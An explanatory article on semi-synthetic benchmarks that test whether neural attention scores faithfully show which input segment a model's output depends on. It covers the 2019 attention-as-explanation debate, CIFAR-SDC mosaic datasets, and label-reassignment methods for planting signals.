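# Semi-synthetic benchmarks for attention interpretability

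## Attention scores and why they need a known answer

Semi-synthetic benchmarks for attention interpretability are datasets for checking whether a neural network's attention scores mark the part of the input that its output depends on. Researchers take real or realistic material, such as photographs, text or medical scans, and add a signal that determines the correct label. They record where the signal is but train the network only on the inputs and labels. Once the network labels new inputs accurately, they check whether its attention scores are highest where they put the signal.

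Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, and it is now part of nearly every large language model and many image models. Developers often display attention scores as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on an X-ray or a paragraph, and users tend to take the bright region as the reason for the output. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether that interpretation is correct.

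### From scores to weights

An attention mechanism works on an input cut into segments: the words of a sentence, the patches of an image, the slices of a scan. Each segment i has a vector x_i, a list of numbers that represents its content. Part of the network computes a score s_i for every segment, and a function called softmax turns the m scores into weights:

α_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_m))

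The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. The weights together form the attention vector. The mechanism multiplies each segment's vector by its weight and passes the sum α_1x_1 + … + α_mx_m to the part of the network that produces the label.

Suppose the words in the three-word review "a dreadful film" have scores of 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. If the vectors are (0, 1) for "a", (4, 0) for "dreadful" and (0, 2) for "film", the weighted sum is (2.66, 0.58). A classifier that labels a review negative whenever the first number is large would label this one negative.

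The same arithmetic shows why an attention weight does not necessarily measure how much a word contributed to the label. If the classifier ignores the second number, the word "film" receives almost a quarter of the attention but contributes nothing to the label. Or if an earlier layer has already mixed information between the words, so that all three vectors are close to (2.66, 0.58), any set of weights gives roughly the same sum and the label doesn't change.

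### Plausible and faithful explanations

People have understandable reasons to read attention weights as an explanation. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they look like percentages of credit. Each belongs to something a person can see, such as a word or an image patch, and the network computes them while producing its answer, so no separate explanation tool is needed. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quotes a 2016 paper by Jiwei Li and colleagues for this common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

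Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. A heatmap centred on a tumour is plausible to a radiologist, but it is unfaithful if the model took its answer from somewhere else. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction, which they suggest may be the worst case.

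Expert review cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Reviews of plausibility are still common. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists confirmed that attention heatmaps were consistent with tumour regions, and the paper openly presents this as qualitative evidence, with no pixel-level validation.

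### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace tested faithfulness directly. They trained models for text classification, question answering and inference between sentences, mostly with a BiLSTM, a network that reads text in both directions so that each word's vector also carries information about its neighbours. They reasoned that if attention were faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

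Jain and Wallace compared attention scores in a BiLSTM with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's representation, and leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated orderings and 1 for identical ones. On IMDB film reviews, the mean τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the gradient figure fell to 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. A simpler network that processed each word separately reached about 0.65 on the film reviews, and Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's mixing of information between words caused the low agreement.

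"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different weights would change the prediction by replacing the attention vector while keeping the trained model fixed. It shuffled the weights 100 times for each input, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but the search found weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output. It found very different weights for a large share of the inputs. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words seem to settle the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

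Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but rejected their argument from replaced weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and picked new weights separately for each input, so they had not shown that any single trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one explanation, not necessarily the only one, so the existence of another does not refute it.

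Their own experiments had four parts:

- They fixed all weights to be equal. On the hockey and baseball posts the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that is at most 1, went only from 0.942 to 0.934, so attention hardly mattered there and the dataset could not decide the question. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. For patients without diabetes they varied a good deal, which makes the replaced weights of Jain and Wallace less striking.
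- They gave the BiLSTM's weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On the diabetes records this model scored 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete rival model to match the original's predictions while its attention moved as far away as possible. Such rivals did exist. On the film reviews one matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention. The differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found input by input, though, and on three of the four datasets rival weights served the simpler model much worse than the original ones.

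Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

Neither side could compare the attention vector with a correct answer, because nobody knew which words the models had used. Jain and Wallace said that gradients and similar measures are not "ground truth", so a low correlation between them and attention doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The experiment with the simpler model shows that the highlighted words carry information about the label, but not that the original model relied on them.

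The debate has since moved towards intervention and remains unsettled. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a shift from looking at weights to switching off attention heads (the parallel attention units of a transformer) and measuring what changes. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, still call the question contested. They raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 per cent in small language models and mostly saw no benefit, though they confirmed the increase only at short range. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied medical models that answer questions about chest X-rays and found that attention bore little relation to the patches whose removal changed the answer. The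 correlations were weakly negative for most models on one dataset and close to zero on another. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as a useful partial explanation, citing Wiegreffe and Pinter in support.

The choice of attention head matters too. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) could show this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* because they had a known answer. They gave language models passages that contradicted what the models had memorised, for instance that a Welsh football club has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have taken it from the passage. They ranked the words by attention and averaged the reciprocal of the answer's rank, so a score of 1 means the answer always came first. With two competing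 passages, a head from the last layer scored 0.162, while a head chosen from the whole network because it favoured the given answer over its rival scored 0.526. Whether attention is explanation may therefore depend on the head, even within one model.

### Why natural data rarely supply the answer

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary case in which a team trains a network to detect cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre's images contain far more cancers and have a small timestamp in the top-left corner, so the network can do well by detecting the timestamp. If it does, a faithful heatmap would highlight the corner, but a radiologist asked to mark the evidence would outline tumours. An unfaithful heatmap could therefore match the radiologist's marks better than a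 faithful one.

If the team knew about the timestamp, it could compare predictions with and without it. But people use heatmaps to find cues they do not know about, and no list of possible cues is complete. The team also cannot tell from the images and labels alone whether the network learned to use the timestamp or ignored it and learned to use real medical signs.

A common way around the problem is to delete the highlighted region and see whether the prediction changes. Zhou and colleagues note that this can mislead when either of two cues is enough for the label, because deleting one leaves the prediction unchanged and makes that cue wrongly appear useless. The result also depends on how the region is deleted. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared heatmap methods on breast MRI scans by deleting the highest-ranked patches first and averaging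 the model's remaining confidence, where lower is better. When they painted the patches black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random ordering 0.355, so the test barely separated them. When they blocked the patches inside the network's attention computation, the best method scored 0.336 and the random ordering 0.512. The order of the two best methods also varied with the deletion technique, although the differences between them were within the statistical uncertainty.

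### Three kinds of test data

Researchers can get a reference answer from three kinds of data, and each has its price.

Synthetic data come entirely from a formula, so everything about them is known. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) use points in a plane as some of their inputs, which lets them plot exactly what the network does. But a result on points in a plane may not carry over to photographs or scans.

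Annotated real data are natural inputs on which people have marked the relevant region, for example with boxes around objects in photographs or radiologists' outlines on X-rays. They keep all the complexity of real inputs, but the marks don't establish what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using such labels to test faithfulness because the labels record what people think the model *should* use.

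Semi-synthetic data lie between real and fully synthetic data. They consist of real material, or material matched to its statistics, with a designed signal at a known location. Zhou and colleagues call their version "semi-natural". The foreground segment determines the label by construction, and a background segment carries no information about the label. However, the signal in these data is not natural. A planted watermark may be easier or harder to learn than a faint tumour, and its link to the label is cleaner than that of almost any signal in a hospital archive.

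### Plant, hide, train, compare

To build a semi-synthetic benchmark from the X-rays, researchers start with images that have no timestamp and add a watermark to those in one class, recording which pixels they alter. They also have to break the link between the label and the rest of the image, because a network that can still recognise the cancer can predict the label without the watermark.

They then train the network on images and labels only, without the watermark's location. In their tests, Pandey and colleagues likewise withhold the position of the foreground, the one segment among several that decides the label. If the training data included the location, attention might match the watermark only because the network had learned to reproduce the locations it was given.

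After training, the researchers measure accuracy on new images before they look at the attention. A network that performs at chance may never have found the watermark, in which case there is no correct answer to compare its attention vector with. If accuracy is higher than the rest of the image would allow, the network must be using the planted signal, and the researchers can compare its attention vector with the recorded location. This procedure avoids the objection to human labels because the reference answer follows from how the researchers built the data and from the network's measured accuracy, so no annotator has to guess what the network used.

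## Mosaic datasets in which one segment decides the label

The image in the X-ray example contains possible clues to the label besides the watermark, and researchers have to remove them. They can avoid this work by assembling each input from separate pieces, only one of which has any connection to the label. Pandey and colleagues call such an input a mosaic instance and the task of labelling it selective dependence classification (SDC).

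A mosaic instance x has m segments, x_1 to x_m, each of which is a list of d numbers. The segment at position i* is the foreground and the other m − 1 are background. A labelling function L gives the mosaic one of k classes, using only the foreground:

L([x_1, x_2, …, x_m]) = g*(x_i*)

The function g* gives the correct class of a single segment. Swapping one background segment for another or moving the foreground to a new position does not change the label.

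### The sampling algorithm

Pandey and colleagues generate the segments from k + 1 probability distributions. D_1 to D_k produce the foreground segments, one distribution for each class, and D_0 produces all the background segments. Their algorithm takes m and these distributions and makes one labelled mosaic in five steps:

1. Pick the foreground position i* at random from 1 to m.
2. Pick the label y at random from 1 to k.
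3. For every position except i*, draw a segment from D_0, independently of all the other draws.
4. Draw the segment at position i* from D_y.
5. Return the m segments in order, together with y.

The background carries no information about the label because step 3 does not use y. The foreground's position carries none either, because steps 1 and 2 are independent. Step 5 leaves out this position, i*, so it stays hidden during training.

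Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, restate the task with a hidden variable Z for the foreground's position. In their version the probability that the foreground is at position i is a softmax over scores f*(x_1), …, f*(x_m), one for each segment. With labels and positions drawn uniformly, as in the algorithm, Bayes' rule gives the ideal score:

f*(x) = log( (D_1(x) + … + D_k(x)) / (k · D_0(x)) )

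D_c(x) is the probability density of segment x under distribution D_c. A segment scores high if it is common among foregrounds and rare among backgrounds. Each score depends only on its own segment, so an ideal network can score each one without using the others. If foregrounds and backgrounds had the same distribution, every score would be zero and nobody could tell from the mosaic where the foreground was.

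### Building one CIFAR-SDC instance

Each mosaic in CIFAR-SDC, the main dataset of Pandey and colleagues, has nine segments taken from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes of equal size. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d is 3,072. The foreground comes from one of three classes (car, plane or bird) and the background from the other seven (cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck).

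For example, suppose step 1 gives position 6 and step 2 gives "plane". We fill the other eight positions with photographs drawn from the background classes and get, in order, a frog, a truck, a horse, a ship, a deer, a cat, a dog and another ship. At least one class has to repeat because there are eight positions and only seven background classes. We then put a randomly chosen photograph of a plane in position 6. The network receives the nine photographs (27,648 numbers) and the label "plane", but not the position of the plane.

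A network can still learn from many mosaics that the plane matters, because frogs appear about equally often with all three labels, while planes appear only in mosaics labelled "plane".

Pandey and colleagues sampled 40,000 mosaics and held out 10,000 of them for testing. The 40,000 foregrounds come from at most 18,000 photographs, so many photographs must appear more than once. They do not specify whether training and test mosaics share photographs. If they do, a network that had memorised particular planes could score well on the test without being able to recognise new ones, though the foreground would still be the only segment connected to the label.

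The photographs, with their awkward angles and messy scenery, are real, and so are their class names. The researchers designed everything else: which classes count as foreground, how often each appears, where the foreground goes and how the segments combine. Pandey and colleagues call the task "cartoon-like" and do not expect patches of a real image to be independent. For example, the patches around a plane in an ordinary photograph often show sky, which is itself evidence for a plane.

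Each segment in CIFAR-SDC is a whole photograph, so the benchmark can test whether attention finds the right segment, but not which pixels inside it the network used. For example, a network might recognise planes by the sky behind them, and its attention would still count as correct if it chose the photograph with the plane.

### The focus-classify attention model

Pandey and colleagues pair the task with a deliberately simple network, the focus-classify attention model (FCAM). It has two parts. The focus network f turns one segment into one score, and the classification network g turns one segment-sized input into k class scores. The model applies f to each segment separately and uses softmax to produce the attention vector:

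α(x) = softmax(f(x_1), …, f(x_m))

It then adds up the segments according to their weights and classifies the result:

h(x) = softmax( g( α_1(x)x_1 + … + α_m(x)x_m ) )

The output h(x) is a list of k class probabilities. On CIFAR-SDC, both f and g are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Each has six convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers.

When the segments are photographs, their weighted sum is a pixel-by-pixel blend of all nine. If the focus network gives the plane a score of 3 and every other photograph a score of 0, the plane gets a weight of 0.715 and the others about 0.036 each. The classification network then receives a fairly clear image of the plane with faint traces of the other eight photographs. Before training, the focus network gives all nine about the same weight, 0.111, and the plane is hard to make out.

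Ideally, the foreground segment gets a weight of 1 and every other segment gets 0. Training doesn't enforce this, because the network is rewarded only for correct labels. Pandey and colleagues therefore measure how often the foreground segment gets the highest focus score, and they call this share FT (focus true).

They also test a variant that is closer to attention models in practical use. It replaces each raw segment x_j in the weighted sum with φ(x_j), the output of a hidden layer of the focus network:

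h(x) = softmax( g( α_1(x)φ(x_1) + … + α_m(x)φ(x_m) ) )

A hidden layer may represent wings and hulls with different numbers, so a plane and a ship can remain distinguishable after their hidden representations are averaged, even where averaging their pixels would blur them together. Pandey and colleagues suspect that this variant has a significant advantage when foreground and background look alike. Because φ processes each segment separately, each attention weight still applies to a single segment, unlike a weight in the BiLSTM of the 2019 dispute.

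### What the design choices control

The more segments a mosaic has, the more the background dilutes the foreground. With the same focus scores as before, 3 for the foreground and 0 for the rest, the foreground gets 83 per cent of the attention in a mosaic of five segments, 72 per cent with nine and 51 per cent with twenty. The focus network therefore has to separate foreground from background more sharply in a larger mosaic to produce an equally clear blend. Vashisht and Ramaswamy built mosaics with five and twenty CIFAR-10 photographs, and the accuracy of a standard FCAM fell from 75.3 per cent on the smaller ones to 65.2 per cent on the larger. The chance of attention finding the foreground by luck also falls, from one in five with five segments to one in twenty with twenty.

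The more similar the foreground and background segments are, the more the focus network must learn about their content. If the background segments in CIFAR-SDC were plain grey squares, the network could find the foreground by looking for any colour or contrast. With real photographs it has to learn finer distinctions, since trucks look like cars and a ship on blue water can resemble a plane in a blue sky. In the synthetic data of Pandey and colleagues, each of three foreground classes is one cluster of points and the background has several clusters, so the researchers can set the similarity directly by moving the clusters.

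The number of classes mainly affects the classification network. With three equally common classes, guessing is 33 per cent accurate, so a score of 40 per cent is weak evidence that the model has found anything. With more classes, guessing is less accurate and the classification network needs more detail from the foreground. Vashisht and Ramaswamy also used CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of class number because they trained on 50,000 mosaics instead of 10,000 and used different network architectures.

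Placing the foreground segment at random prevents a network that receives the whole mosaic at once from solving the task by using a fixed position. An FCAM could not use position even if the foreground were always in the top-left corner, because f receives each segment without its position.

### Why a classifier on the whole mosaic fails

Pandey and colleagues observed that ordinary classifiers trained on all nine photographs together do well on the training mosaics but perform close to random on the test mosaics. They tentatively suggest that the models have trouble learning that the label stays the same when the segments change places.

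Pandey and colleagues show why this is hard with a smaller case, in which each mosaic has two segments and each segment is a single number. The foreground numbers alone are easy to sort into two classes. But the foreground can come first or second in a mosaic, so each class occupies two mirror-image regions of the plane, and a classifier has to learn both. With nine segments, the foreground has nine possible positions, and the eight background segments also vary.

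A large network can reach high training accuracy without any of this by memorising its 30,000 training mosaics. For example, it can associate a particular frog in position 1 with the label "plane". That association doesn't help on a new mosaic, where the same frog may appear next to a car.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, prove how costly it is to ignore the structure in a closely related task. Their input has m patches of d numbers. One random patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, plus noise, and the others contain only noise. The label is the sign of the pattern. They compare three small networks trained with methods such as gradient descent:

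| Network | How it treats the patches | Training examples, order of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Has no information about where patches begin and end | At least m²d |
| Locally connected | Separates the patches but learns each position separately | At least md |
| Convolutional | Uses the same weights for every patch | About m + d is enough |

The number of training examples the fully connected network needs includes one factor of m for discovering which numbers belong together in a patch, and another for learning the pattern again at every position. For CIFAR-SDC, m²d is 248,832 and m + d is 3,081, a ratio of about 81. These figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the noise level, so they do not predict how many mosaics a real network would need. Real photographs of ships are also harder for a network to ignore than random noise. But the result supports the explanation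 Pandey and colleagues suggest, which is that an FCAM uses the same focus network for every segment, so whatever it learns about planes in one position applies to all nine.

### Earlier tests with planted digits

Researchers had planted objects in images to test visual attention years before CIFAR-SDC. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) created the Translated MNIST task by placing a handwritten MNIST digit at a random location in a larger blank image. For Cluttered Translated MNIST, they also added 8 × 8 pixel fragments of other digits at random locations, four in 60 × 60 pixel images and eight in 100 × 100 pixel images. The network had to identify the complete digit.

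Unlike an FCAM, their attention model took a fixed number of glimpses, each sharp at the centre and blurred further out, and selected the location of the next one. Reinforcement learning trained this selection, with a reward only if the final label was correct. On the smaller cluttered images, the model with eight glimpses misclassified 5.23 per cent of the test cases, compared with 7.83 per cent for a convolutional network and 13.2 per cent for the better of two fully connected networks.

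Even the fully connected networks did far better than guessing, which would be wrong 90% of the time. A classifier that sees the whole input can therefore learn to ignore what surrounds a moving foreground, at least with simple digits and enough data. In the version without clutter, Mnih and colleagues generated new training images continuously, so the effective training set included each of the 50,000 digits at every possible location. The near-random result on CIFAR-SDC is probably due to its harder images and fixed set of 30,000 training mosaics, and more data might improve it.

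Mnih and colleagues knew where each digit was, but they measured accuracy and judged the glimpses by looking at example paths, which showed the model moving towards the digit and avoiding clutter. CIFAR-SDC has the advantage that its input comes in separate segments, so researchers can count the correct choices over the whole test set.

Later versions of the digit task changed the background or the labelling rule. *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes* (2016) varied the amount of clutter so that a model could not find the digit from the number of lit pixels in a region. *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (2014) placed two digits in an image and used their sum as the label. The model moved its glimpses back and forth between the digits and reached an error rate of 2.5 per cent. This task has two foregrounds, so attention to only one of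 them would be incomplete.

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) uses mosaics of photographs only to evaluate explanation methods, not to train the classifier. Each mosaic arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from a target class and two from other classes, and the researchers check whether an explanation method points to the target pair. In SDC, the network learns from mosaics, so researchers can examine what attention it develops when it has to find the foreground by itself.

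### The difference from multiple instance learning

SDC resembles multiple instance learning (MIL), in which a model learns from bags of items and only the whole bag has a label. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, give the standard definition. Each item in a bag has a hidden label y_j of 0 or 1, and the bag's label Y is the largest of them:

Y = max(y_1, …, y_m)

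A bag of items is positive if at least one item is positive, and negative otherwise. A pathology slide cut into patches is an example, since a single patch with cancer cells makes the whole slide positive.

Ilse and colleagues tested their method on bags of MNIST digits, where a bag was positive if it contained at least one 9. They chose 9 because it is easy to confuse with 7 and 4. They built the test bags only from MNIST's test images, so no test image had appeared in training. Their model scores the features of each image, turns the scores into weights with softmax and classifies the weighted average of the features, much like the FCAM variant that averages hidden features.

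Pandey and colleagues argue that MIL is nevertheless the wrong problem for studying attention. A MIL model has to decide whether a bag contains any foreground, so finding a 9 is enough to label the bag. In SDC, every input contains a foreground segment, and the model has to find it and classify it. Because these are separate tasks, researchers can test whether the focus network finds the foreground or the classification network compensates for its errors.

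The difference also affects how researchers can score attention. Every SDC mosaic has exactly one correct segment, whereas a positive bag may contain several 9s and a negative bag contains none. In a negative bag, the softmax weights still sum to one even though no instance is correct.

Adding items also affects MIL and SDC differently. Ilse and colleagues note that larger bags generally make MIL easier, because every item in a negative bag is a known negative example. SDC has no negative bags, since every mosaic contains a foreground segment.

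SDC and MIL are more similar on CIFAR-SDC than they are in general. Cars, planes and birds never appear as background in this dataset, so one could replace the single SDC question with three MIL questions: whether the mosaic contains a car, a plane or a bird. SDC adds the guarantee that exactly one answer is yes.

Other MIL rules differ more from SDC. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) also labels bags positive only if they contain both a 9 and a 7, or at least two 9s. It reports that, in bags whose label required both digits, the attention method of Ilse and colleagues gave a high weight to only one. A score that checked only the highest weight would count this as correct, although the label depended on two images.

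## Planting a signal so that an accurate model must use it

A planted signal gives a reference answer only if the network cannot be accurate without it. If a network labels watermarked X-rays accurately but its attention falls on the lungs, the attention may be misleading, or the network may have ignored the watermark and used the tumours instead.

Mosaics avoid this problem by design, but researchers who plant a signal in whole images, texts or medical records must break the link between the label and the rest of the input themselves. They can change the labels so that the original content no longer predicts them well, or they can draw the surrounding content from the same source for every class.

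### Reassigning the labels

Zhou and colleagues change the labels. For two classes, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", their procedure has four steps:

1. Take an image x with its original label y.
2. Keep the label with probability r and flip it otherwise. Call the result ŷ.
3. Alter the image according to ŷ, for example by adding a watermark if ŷ is "cancer" and leaving the image alone if it is "no cancer".
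4. Train and test the network on the altered images and the new labels.

Suppose r is 0.8. A network that ignores the watermark but recognises every tumour perfectly would give the original label each time, and this matches the new label in 80 per cent of cases. It cannot do better, because nothing in the original image shows which labels the researchers flipped. If r is 0.2, the best strategy is to recognise the tumour and answer the opposite, which is again right 80 per cent of the time. The highest expected accuracy without the watermark is therefore

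p* = max(r, 1 − r)

A network that uses the watermark can reach 100 per cent accuracy. A network whose expected accuracy is above p* must be using the watermark at least some of the time. With r = 0.5, the new label is a coin toss, p* is 50 per cent, and only the watermark in the image predicts the label.

For more than two classes, a matrix R gives the probability of changing each original label into each new one, and the largest entry in the matrix is an upper limit on accuracy. If a three-class dataset keeps each label with probability 0.6 and changes it to either of the others with probability 0.2, no network can exceed 60 per cent accuracy without using the planted signal.

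When r lies between 0.5 and 1, an accurate network may use both the watermark and the lungs, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last. For a perfect network with r = 0.8, the watermark alone raises accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, a gain of 50 points. The lungs alone allow at most 80 per cent accuracy, so adding the watermark to them gains at least 20 points. The average gain is at least 35 of the 50 points, so the watermark should get at least 70 per cent of the credit. In general, the watermark's minimum share for a perfect network is 1.5 − r, which is 100 per cent at r = 0.5 and 50 per cent at r = 1, where the original labels are intact.

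Zhou and colleagues tried the procedure on photographs of birds. They collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr and kept 100 per species for testing. Each network had to distinguish two species, usually two that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of tern. The planted signal was one of five artefacts: blurring around the edge of the picture, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of random pixels, or a watermark with the letters "IMG" and four random digits. In the main experiment they trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, and 70 of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. They examined the heatmaps of only those 70, because the accuracy of the others did not establish that they relied on the artefact to the same degree.

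They also applied the procedure to beer reviews, where attention gave the planted words barely more weight than their share of the text.

### Ruling out luck

The ceiling p* applies to expected accuracy, and a network can exceed it on a particular test set by luck. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate how likely this is. If a network's expected accuracy is at most p*, the probability that it scores p or higher on N test images is at most

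Σ C(N, n) · (p*)ⁿ · (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed from n = pN (rounded down) to n = N

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n images out of N.

A test with two bird species has 200 images. With r = 0.5, a network that ignores the watermark has an even chance of being right on each image, and a score of at least 95 per cent means at least 190 correct answers. Of the 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) equally likely ways for the coin tosses to fall, about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ agree with the network's answers at least 190 times. The probability of such a score is therefore about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so luck is not a serious explanation. Even with only 20 test images, the probability of at least 19 correct answers is about 1 in 50,000.

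The guarantee is much weaker when r is high. With r = 0.9, a network that recognises the species perfectly and ignores the watermark is right 90 per cent of the time on average. It has about a 0.8 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent accuracy on 200 images. If researchers tested 100 such networks, each on freshly reassigned labels, at least one would more likely than not pass by luck. They could avoid this by using more test images or a lower r.

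Even a network with 95 per cent accuracy may be influenced by the rest of the picture in the cases it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues consider this acceptable because it is much more important for users to know where the accuracy comes from.

### Including the places where a mark is missing

Once accuracy shows that the network uses the planted signal, researchers need to know which pixels could have carried it. Zhou and colleagues define the effective region of a change as the set of input features that it alters. If q(m, x) is the image after change m, the effective region is

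φ_m(x) = { i : the value of feature i in q(m, x) differs from its value in x }

For a watermark, these are the pixels it covers. If the watermark's position varies at random within a rectangle, Zhou and colleagues count the whole rectangle.

Now suppose that images labelled "cancer" have a watermark at the top and images labelled "no cancer" have one at the bottom. A network could learn to classify every image correctly by checking only the top edge and answering "no cancer" when it finds no watermark there. For an image with a watermark at the bottom, a faithful heatmap would highlight the empty top edge, because the network based its answer on that area. Researchers who compared the heatmap only with the bottom watermark would wrongly judge the heatmap a failure.

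Zhou and colleagues therefore combine the effective regions of every change they could have made to the image, whatever its label, into a joint effective region. In this example it includes both edges. Nothing outside it carries information about the planted signal, so a heatmap that highlights the lungs is wrong whichever accurate rule the network learned. When only one class has a watermark, an image without one has no altered pixels, but its joint effective region still includes the place where the watermark would have been.

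The joint region makes the test fair but also more lenient. If a network checks only the top edge and its heatmap highlights only the bottom edge, the heatmap would pass even though it is unfaithful. Passing is therefore necessary for an explanation to be correct, but not sufficient.

Missing marks were also a problem in the bird experiment. Zhou and colleagues tested five heatmap methods and measured the share of each heatmap's total strength that fell inside the joint effective region. This share should have been close to 100 per cent for networks trained with r = 0.5, but no method achieved that consistently. The best, SHAP, averaged 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect a watermark and default to the other class if there is none,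 which gives a heatmap little to highlight.

### The objection to two earlier datasets

Researchers had planted signals in images before, but Zhou and colleagues argue that the network did not have to use those signals in two of the earlier datasets.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) cut birds and dogs out of photographs and put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures was 97 per cent accurate on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, so they concluded that it had learned the link between background and label. They then compared heatmaps with an ideal mask that gave all the credit to the background.

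Zhou and colleagues trained a network on this dataset and found that it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, the animals alone and both together. The 97 per cent accuracy shows that the background is enough for the network to answer correctly, but not that the network ignores the animals, so scoring against the ideal mask may penalise a heatmap for correctly highlighting a dog. Label reassignment would fix this. If a coin toss decided whether each animal appeared in front of sky or bamboo, and the label followed the background, recognising dogs would not help the network.

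Adebayo and colleagues also used a second, relaxed mask, which Zhou and colleagues do not mention in their criticism. It weights the ideal mask by the heatmap that the same method produces for the background without an animal. Adebayo and colleagues scored 15 heatmap methods by their visual similarity to each mask, where 1 means identical. Two methods, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, had the lowest scores against the ideal mask, 0.075 and 0.063, but the highest against the relaxed one, 0.98 and 0.89. Scoring against the relaxed mask partly compares a method with itself, so a high score may only mean that the method treats the background the same with and without an animal.

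Yang and Kim (2019) made the other dataset, described in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of ten types of scene. In one experiment, networks had to name the scene, and a dog appeared in every picture of some scene types and in none of the others. According to Zhou and colleagues, Yang and Kim expect the dog to receive a high score because it is correlated with the label, although the network could rely on the scenery alone.

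In the original paper, Yang and Kim make the more limited claim that they know whether a feature should matter more to one network than to another, but not exactly how important it is to either. For example, if one network is trained on images where dogs appear only in bamboo forests, and another on images where dogs appear in every scene, the dog helps only the first network identify the scene. A good heatmap method should therefore assign the dog more importance in the first network.

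Yang and Kim also checked this by removing the dog from pictures of bamboo forests. When dogs had appeared only in bamboo forests during training, accuracy on those pictures fell from 97 to 78 per cent. When dogs had appeared in all ten scene types, it fell only from 95 to 93 per cent. The networks in the first case seemed to use the dog, although they could still recognise most of the forests without it. The effect dropped abruptly as dogs appeared in more scene types, whereas Yang and Kim had wanted a gradual scale. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points, with no clear trend, when it had appeared in one to six scene types, and changed accuracy by at most 2 points when it had appeared in seven or more.

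Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this check but question what it measures. If every bamboo forest in the training images contained a dog, a network may misclassify a bamboo forest without one because the picture is unfamiliar, even if the network doesn't normally rely on the dog. This is a reasonable doubt about the 19-point drop. Reassigning labels avoids the problem because researchers can draw their conclusion from accuracy on ordinary test images, with nothing removed.

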